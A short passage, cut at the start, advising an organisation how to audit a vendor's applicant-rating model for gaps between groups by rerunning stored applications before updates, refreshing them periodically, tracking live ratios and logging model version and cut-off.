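stored applications from each group, and it can run them before any applicant encounters the new version. It should therefore ask the vendor for advance notice of updates and temporary access to both versions.

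The stored applications will become outdated as jobs and applicants change, so the chain should replace some of them every few months. It should also keep calculating the live ratios, since recruiters may react to the new ratings in ways that a rerun cannot show. Each record should include the date, the model version and the cut-off in force, because without them nobody can later tell whether a change in the gap came from the model or from the applicants.
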